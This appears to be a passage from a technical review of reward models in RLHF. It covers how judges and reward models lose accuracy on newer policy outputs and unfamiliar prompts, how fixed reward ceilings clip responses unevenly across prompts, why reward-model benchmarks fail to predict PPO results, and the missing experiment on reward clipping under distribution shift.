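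On Olympiad-style mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers, whichever of three methods was used to train it. Part of this drop could arise because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot, and part because the judges were unfamiliar with the newer answers. Retraining separates these explanations because the test pairs stay the same. Judges trained on the newer answers always did better on those pairs, by up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge. So unfamiliarity accounts for part of the loss, and the loss can be as large as the one LeVine and colleagues found for translated responses.

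By contrast, judges trained on newer answers assessed older ones about as well as judges trained on the older ones, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers also worked, and for two of the three judges it did nearly as well as training a new judge from scratch. This supports refitting the reward model as the policy improves.

Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training set. Both sets of questions came from the same source, so this gap reflects whether the judges had trained on the questions rather than a change of subject. Performance could drop further in another domain.

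These judges only choose between two answers, so their verdicts are as bounded as pass/fail rewards, but they still became less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

### Where a ceiling falls on a new prompt

A fixed ceiling can also clip a different share of responses on each prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if a response's score matches its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. It tested a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data by scoring 100 responses to each of ten test prompts. On most prompts, score and rank differed considerably, and the size of the difference varied by prompt. The sample is small, but the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so calibration is unlikely to be better in new domains.

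Centring removes differences between prompts in the level of scores but not in their spread, so a ceiling on the centred reward still clips a different share of responses on each prompt. Suppose scores are normally distributed around the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 3 on another. A ceiling one point above the reference clips 2% of responses to the first prompt and 37% of responses to the second. A developer who tuned the ceiling on prompts like the first would lose much of the learning signal on prompts like the second.

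### Benchmarks that miss the shift

Tests of reward models use fixed responses, so they can fail to account for how responses shift during training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a newer benchmark whose scores do not reliably predict results after PPO. Some of the reward models it tested came from a different model line than the policy or had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. These models did well on the benchmark and at selecting the best of several responses, but policies trained against them with PPO lagged behind. Among five well-matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, while average results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. Matching the reward model to the policy and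 its prompts therefore mattered more than several points on the benchmark.

The policy factor may explain the difference between best-of-n and PPO. For best-of-n, it is n/√(2n − 1) if no scores are tied, or about 2.9 for n = 16. This holds for any reward, bounded or not, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. PPO has no such limit, so it can move much further into text that a mismatched reward model scores inaccurately.

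### How trained policies do on new prompts

A policy can still do well on new prompts where the reward model fails, because the trained policy answers without it. Its performance depends on whether the behavior it learned on the training prompts carries over. Reward model errors on new prompts can affect best-of-n directly, because best-of-n uses the reward model to score responses to each prompt.

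Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using LLaMA 7B, an early open model. They compared a supervised model, trained only on example responses, with PPO and best-of-16. GPT-4 judged each response against a reference answer. PPO's reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

For one task, Kirk and colleagues took models trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. All three did worse on the news articles, by similar amounts, and their ranking stayed the same, with best-of-16 first, PPO second and the supervised model last. The reward model's accuracy was 75.8% on comparisons of Reddit summaries and 71.6% on comparisons of news summaries. Labellers also agree less often about news summaries, so the researchers think it plausible that the reward model is no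 worse at judging them.

The other task was following general instructions. PPO did best on every test, ahead of best-of-16. On AlpacaEval, a mild shift, performance dropped about equally for all three methods. On instructions with several dependent steps, a harder shift, it dropped much less for PPO than for the supervised model. So training against a learned reward can carry over well to new prompts, and the reward as stated had no clip. The models are old, though, and GPT-4's preferences may partly overlap with the reward model's.

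PPO also made the summaries of a given post much less varied. Kirk and colleagues tried to recover some variety with a stronger KL penalty, but this lowered both quality and variety. A bounded reward acts partly like a stronger penalty, so it may not restore variety either.

More recent work on reasoning confirms that a change in the training signal can have different effects inside and outside the training domain. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) adjusts the advantages of individual tokens in mathematics training. When it adjusted only the tokens in incorrect responses, most of the gain in mathematics remained, but the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.2% lower. Adjusting only the tokens in correct responses had the opposite effect. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed this difference, and could also miss effects of reward clipping.

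### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary reward clipping by itself and compare the resulting policies on familiar and shifted prompts. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close. It trained Llama3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics with six clipping ranges and kept the rest of the training set-up fixed. Accuracy on held-out problems was 57% with a range of ±1, 54% with ±3, 58% with ±5, 52% with ±10 and 58% with no clipping. Accuracy shows no trend across these ranges, and the paper concludes that clipping is a secondary choice in this set-up.

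That conclusion may not extend to a fixed reward model. The method learns its reward by training a network to distinguish the policy's solutions from an expert's, and it updates this network three times for every policy update. The reward therefore adapts as the policy's responses change, which removes much of the response shift that a bound might protect against. The test problems also came from the same dataset as the training problems.

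The comparison by Fu and colleagues includes clipping and uses benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training set, but it was not designed to measure shift. Several of its policies, including the one with the moving clip, had broken down so completely that they would fail on any prompt. PAR's high scores on these benchmarks show that its policy still worked on other prompts, but they don't show that the bound made it generalise better. Testing that would require training policies with different reward ceilings to the same quality on familiar prompts, at the same KL divergence, and then comparing them on unfamiliar prompts.
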